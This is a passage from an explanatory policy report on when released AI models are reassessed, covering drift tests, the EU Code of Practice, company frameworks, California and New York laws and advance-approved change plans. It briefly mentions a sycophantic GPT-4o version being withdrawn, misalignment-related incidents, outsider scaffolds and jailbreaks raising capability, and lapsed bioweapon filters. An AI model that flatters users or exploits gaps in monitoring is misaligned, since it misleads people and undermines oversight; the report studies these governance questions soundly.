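| Test after listed events | Finds the gain before launch | Finds it before launch | Finds it only if someone tells the provider |
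| Weekly drift test on the provider's product | Finds the gain within about a week | Finds it within about a week | Misses it |

Event triggers are better than dates for changes the provider makes, because the provider can test each change before customers receive it. But the rule must list the events precisely. If it refers only to "significant" changes, a provider can decide that giving the model a browser is not significant. Even with a precise list, several small changes that are not on it might add up to a large gain.

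A drift test can detect such a gain even if nobody predicted which change would matter. It needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance, and tasks that let the model use the new browser. It should also compare each result with the release-day score, because a system that gained one point a week would never set off a five-point alarm based on the previous week's score, even though it would be five points above its release-day score after five weeks.

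Scaffolds built by outsiders are the strongest argument for also reassessing models on a fixed schedule. They change nothing in the provider's product, so the provider's list of events that trigger reassessment and its drift test can both miss them. At each scheduled reassessment, testers can search for the best scaffolds and jailbreaks published by others and try them on the released model.

In this example, testers on both the three-monthly and six-monthly schedules find the scaffold in month six, two months after the system became dangerous. The shorter interval still has an advantage, because a test in month three would show that the score had reached 47%, reducing the margin from 20 points to 13. A developer whose policy was to keep a margin of at least 15 points would then have strengthened the safeguards a month before the scaffold appeared.

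## What company policies and laws require after release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses dates, listed events and measured changes as triggers for reassessment. Company policies are looser, and the main American state laws let developers decide when a change is large enough to matter.

### The EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the safety rules for the most advanced models. A provider can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code or in another way. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The obligations underlying the Code took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, test models and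 order recalls began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Before release, a signatory completes a full risk assessment and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must justify the release, including a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

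In the report, the provider also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how those future versions may differ in capability and which new safeguards it plans. This gives the AI Office early warning of retraining, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve the plans.

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests after release, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points". The provider chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages severe risks. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, wider user access, more inference compute or a new tool. Worrying results should lead to deeper testing. Measure 3.5 also requires monitoring until the provider retires the model. For most models, the provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on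 the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

Measure 7.6 sets out when the provider must update the Model Report itself:

| Situation | Deadline for the update |
|---|---|
| A deliberate change to the model materially undermines the case for release | Before the change reaches the market |
| The provider learns of something else that materially undermines the case | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
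| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | At least every six months, unless an exemption applies |

The Code's examples of undermining include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, access to more tools, or more inference compute. They also include new uses of the model, serious incidents, and advances in testing that suggest the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

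A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an already assessed model for every risk the provider has identified. To meet this last condition, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the assessed model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

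For an update, the provider has to repeat the full assessment process, although it may reuse any part that is still appropriate.

### Three cases under Measure 7.6

Suppose a provider retrains its coding assistant four months after launch and serves the new version under the old name. Keeping the name makes no difference, because the Code defines a model to include all the versions that together create the risk. Retraining is a deliberate change, so if it undermines the case for release, the provider must finish the new assessment before customers receive the new version.

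The word "material" is hard to apply. If the assistant's score on cyber tasks rises from 40% to 47%, and the provider considers 60% dangerous, the provider could argue that the case for release still stands, unless its report had relied on a 15-point margin, since only 13 points remain. The provider makes the first judgement, and it can't judge the size of the gain without testing, so Measure 7.6 depends on well-chosen trigger points under Measure 1.2. Customers may also not be told about the retrain, because the updated report goes to the AI Office and the provider has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

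In the second case, a customer builds a scaffold that makes the assistant far better at attacking networks. The Code defines "use" to include use by others and lists material changes in how people integrate a model into AI systems as grounds for an update. But the provider has not changed the model, so the rule about assessing deliberate changes first does not apply. The provider only has to act within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the scaffold. Monitoring public forums and software repositories, which the Code suggests, might reveal a published scaffold but not a private one.

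It is also unclear whether the scaffold ends the exemption for unchanged capabilities. A provider could argue that the model's capabilities are unchanged because its weights are the same. The Code's definition of elicitation partly supports this, because it treats capability as what testers can likely bring out of a model, not what the model shows in one setup. But on that reading the original assessment understated the model's capabilities, and a materially inaccurate assessment is itself a ground for an update. The provider might therefore avoid the six-monthly deadline, but it would still have to correct the report once it knew the assessment was inaccurate.

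The wording is hardest to apply to the third case, an assistant whose weights change every day. The provider chose to train it continuously but did not choose what it would learn each day. If each update counts as a deliberate and material change, the assistant can't operate as designed, because the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. If the provider judges each update separately, it may never find one that is material. An assistant that gained 0.1 percentage points a day on the cyber tasks would go from 40% to 58% in 180 days without a noticeable jump on any day.

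The Code does not spell this out, but the better reading is that each day's model should be compared with the one described in the last Model Report, since that report contains the justification that the changes might undermine. The six-monthly update is a more reliable safeguard, because a provider can't claim that a system's capabilities are unchanged if it has kept learning. In this example, though, the update would arrive when the assistant was two points from the danger line.

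Fast release cycles weaken the six-month rule for all three systems. A provider can skip the update if a more capable model is less than a month away, and once that model is out, the older one may no longer be among the provider's most capable. The rule may then never apply to the older model, even if customers still use it. The provider would only have to respond when it has grounds to think its justification has failed.

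### Anthropic's changing intervals

Anthropic has had a written reassessment rule since 2023, longer than most developers, and has changed it several times. The first version required a new assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit. The company judged that the extra time had improved the tests, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months.

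Anthropic had a better reason to double the interval than a three-day delay. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of testing well. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that one set was not designed to establish the six-fold compute buffer the policy then required. The new rule set the interval at six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements", so it directly targeted gains from better fine-tuning and scaffolds.

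Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this rule with Risk Reports. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and certain internal ones, so an old model is reviewed again even if nothing has replaced it. Anthropic must present the evidence for each model, but the policy doesn't set a deadline for testing or limit how old the evidence can be.

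In practice, the newest models get most of the attention. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long and has a section of a page or two on models other than Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. This is sensible if the older models are weaker, but a section that short has little room for new evidence on each one.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its rules for reports between these dates, which it calls off-cycle updates. It must now publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. Neither rule clearly covers improvements to a model after its release. A better scaffold can improve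 a model without a new release, and a retrained version of a mid-range model could gain a great deal without overtaking Anthropic's strongest one, so Anthropic can leave the analysis of such gains to the next Risk Report.

The wait grew slightly in July 2026, when version 3.4 allowed a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic used the full allowance and published its next report six months later, a change made the day after the first report's cut-off would go unreported for about seven months. The August report used all 30 days, with a cut-off of 15 July and publication on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the cut-off fell before the release of Claude Opus 5, so the report did not have to cover that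 model.

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

The rewrite also changed what happens after a bad result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy does not promise this unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide how a report affects deployment. The Code, by contrast, requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find a risk unacceptable.

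### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the scoring of frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its requirements to events. It applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also applies when OpenAI changes how it deploys an existing model so that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, for instance by enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding a major feature. This would cover a new web browser for the coding assistant. A scaffold built by a customer is less clearly covered, because OpenAI has not changed the model or how it deploys it.

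In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its September 2025 framework drops these numbers and calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

| Rules | Regular interval for released models | Change that calls for a new assessment |
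|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Six months for the most capable, with exemptions | Anything that materially undermines the case for release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a model significantly more capable than any already analysed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | A significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

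All four rely on words such as "material" or "significant", and the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. Companies that have signed the Code must follow its stricter rules for models on the EU market, whatever their own frameworks require.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On evaluation frequency, which bears directly on reassessment, Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

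Scores were lower for explaining how post-training improvements affect a capability assessment. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Microsoft received its score for promising to retest its models at least every six months to see how much fine-tuning and tools had added to their capabilities. Seven companies again scored 10% or less. On a related criterion, ten companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation becoming cheaper. Under most frameworks, a company would therefore have no instruction to look for scaffolds built by outsiders.

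Stelling and colleagues scored what companies commit to in the documents, not what they do or how well they do it. A company that tested its models every week could score zero if it had not written this down. Anthropic's perfect score rested on wording that the company replaced about two months later. Its current policy still sets an interval for reports but has no compute-based trigger, so it would probably score lower on the same criterion.

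### Substantial modification in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes computing used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer does later. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

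The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 leaves the definition of a substantial modification to each large developer, which must explain in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could set a limit on benchmark gains, while another could promise to consider all relevant circumstances. Developers must follow their published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that violating one can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague definitions,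 since precise ones are easier to violate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the state's governor negotiated amendments, it closely follows California's law. Both laws require developers to report on substantially modified models and give them a role in determining which modifications are substantial. The laws differ more in enforcement and in the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

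Neither law sets a date for retesting a released model. Both require large developers to review their frameworks every year, but a company can do this without running a test. Whether the silent retrain requires a new report depends on how the company defines a modified model. The customer's scaffold doesn't require one, because the developer has not deployed a modified model. For the assistant that learns every day, a careful framework would have the company add up the changes since the last report, but neither law requires this.

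These laws also depend on the policies they were meant to strengthen. GovAI describes frameworks such as Anthropic's as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company that loosens its definition of a significant change may therefore also loosen part of its legal duty, though in California it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

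A regulator can avoid disputes over each update by agreeing beforehand on which updates are allowed. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores exams. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after any substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That description must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

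Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so "advance approval" can mean that a company has approved its own plan. Article 43(4) would apply to a recruitment product built on a general-purpose model, but it does not apply to the model itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a stricter version for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

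The plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a test set that the developers have never used for training. The developers could not release a version that finds only 88%. A version that also looks for tumours would need its own application, however well it performs, because it has a new purpose.

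The same method could make daily learning workable for the coding assistant. A plan might allow updates as long as the true score on a set of cyber tasks stays below 50%, ten points short of the danger line. The provider would have to allow for chance when testing this. With 400 independent questions, the standard error near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. To be about 95% confident that the true score is below 50%, the measured score must be below

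50 − 1.645 × 2.5 ≈ 45.9%.

An update that scored 47% would have to wait for a larger test or a full reassessment.

However, advance approval suits medical software better than general-purpose models. The stroke detector has one task, and everybody agrees on what counts as an improvement. A plan for the coding assistant could limit only the dangerous skills that its authors thought to test, and training on ordinary work might improve a dangerous skill they had left out. The plan also could not bind a customer who writes a new scaffold, so the provider would still need to run full tests regularly.

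A provider could adopt much of this under the existing Code. It already has to disclose its development plans for six months and list the conditions that would invalidate its justification. If it wrote those conditions as measurable limits, such as a score of 45.9% on a named test, the AI Office could check whether an update had broken them. The main difference would be that no regulator would have approved the limits before release.

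### Decisions that reassessment has changed

Rules on reassessment are useful only if the results can change what a developer does. The clearest reversals of a release so far came from monitoring products after an update. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and an o4-mini snapshot within a week. Neither decision followed a scheduled test of dangerous capabilities.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also said that it did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and does not link the decision on Model 2 to the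 new rating.

The report also disclosed a failed safeguard. According to The Next Web's account of it, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Regular reporting made the lapse public, but only about four months after it ended, so the report's publication didn't bring about the fix.

Incidents had a quicker effect on Anthropic's internal work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitoring classifier. It later resumed most of the training but kept some environments closed until staff could review them. This shows that Anthropic will interrupt valuable work over safety, though the public was not using the models involved.

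Outside review can challenge a developer's reassessment, but it is slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, but noted that neither the report nor the review applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

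The largest recent decision came on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause applies to future releases, and customers kept the models they already had. None of these episodes involved a developer restricting or withdrawing a released model because of a scheduled retest of its dangerous capabilities.
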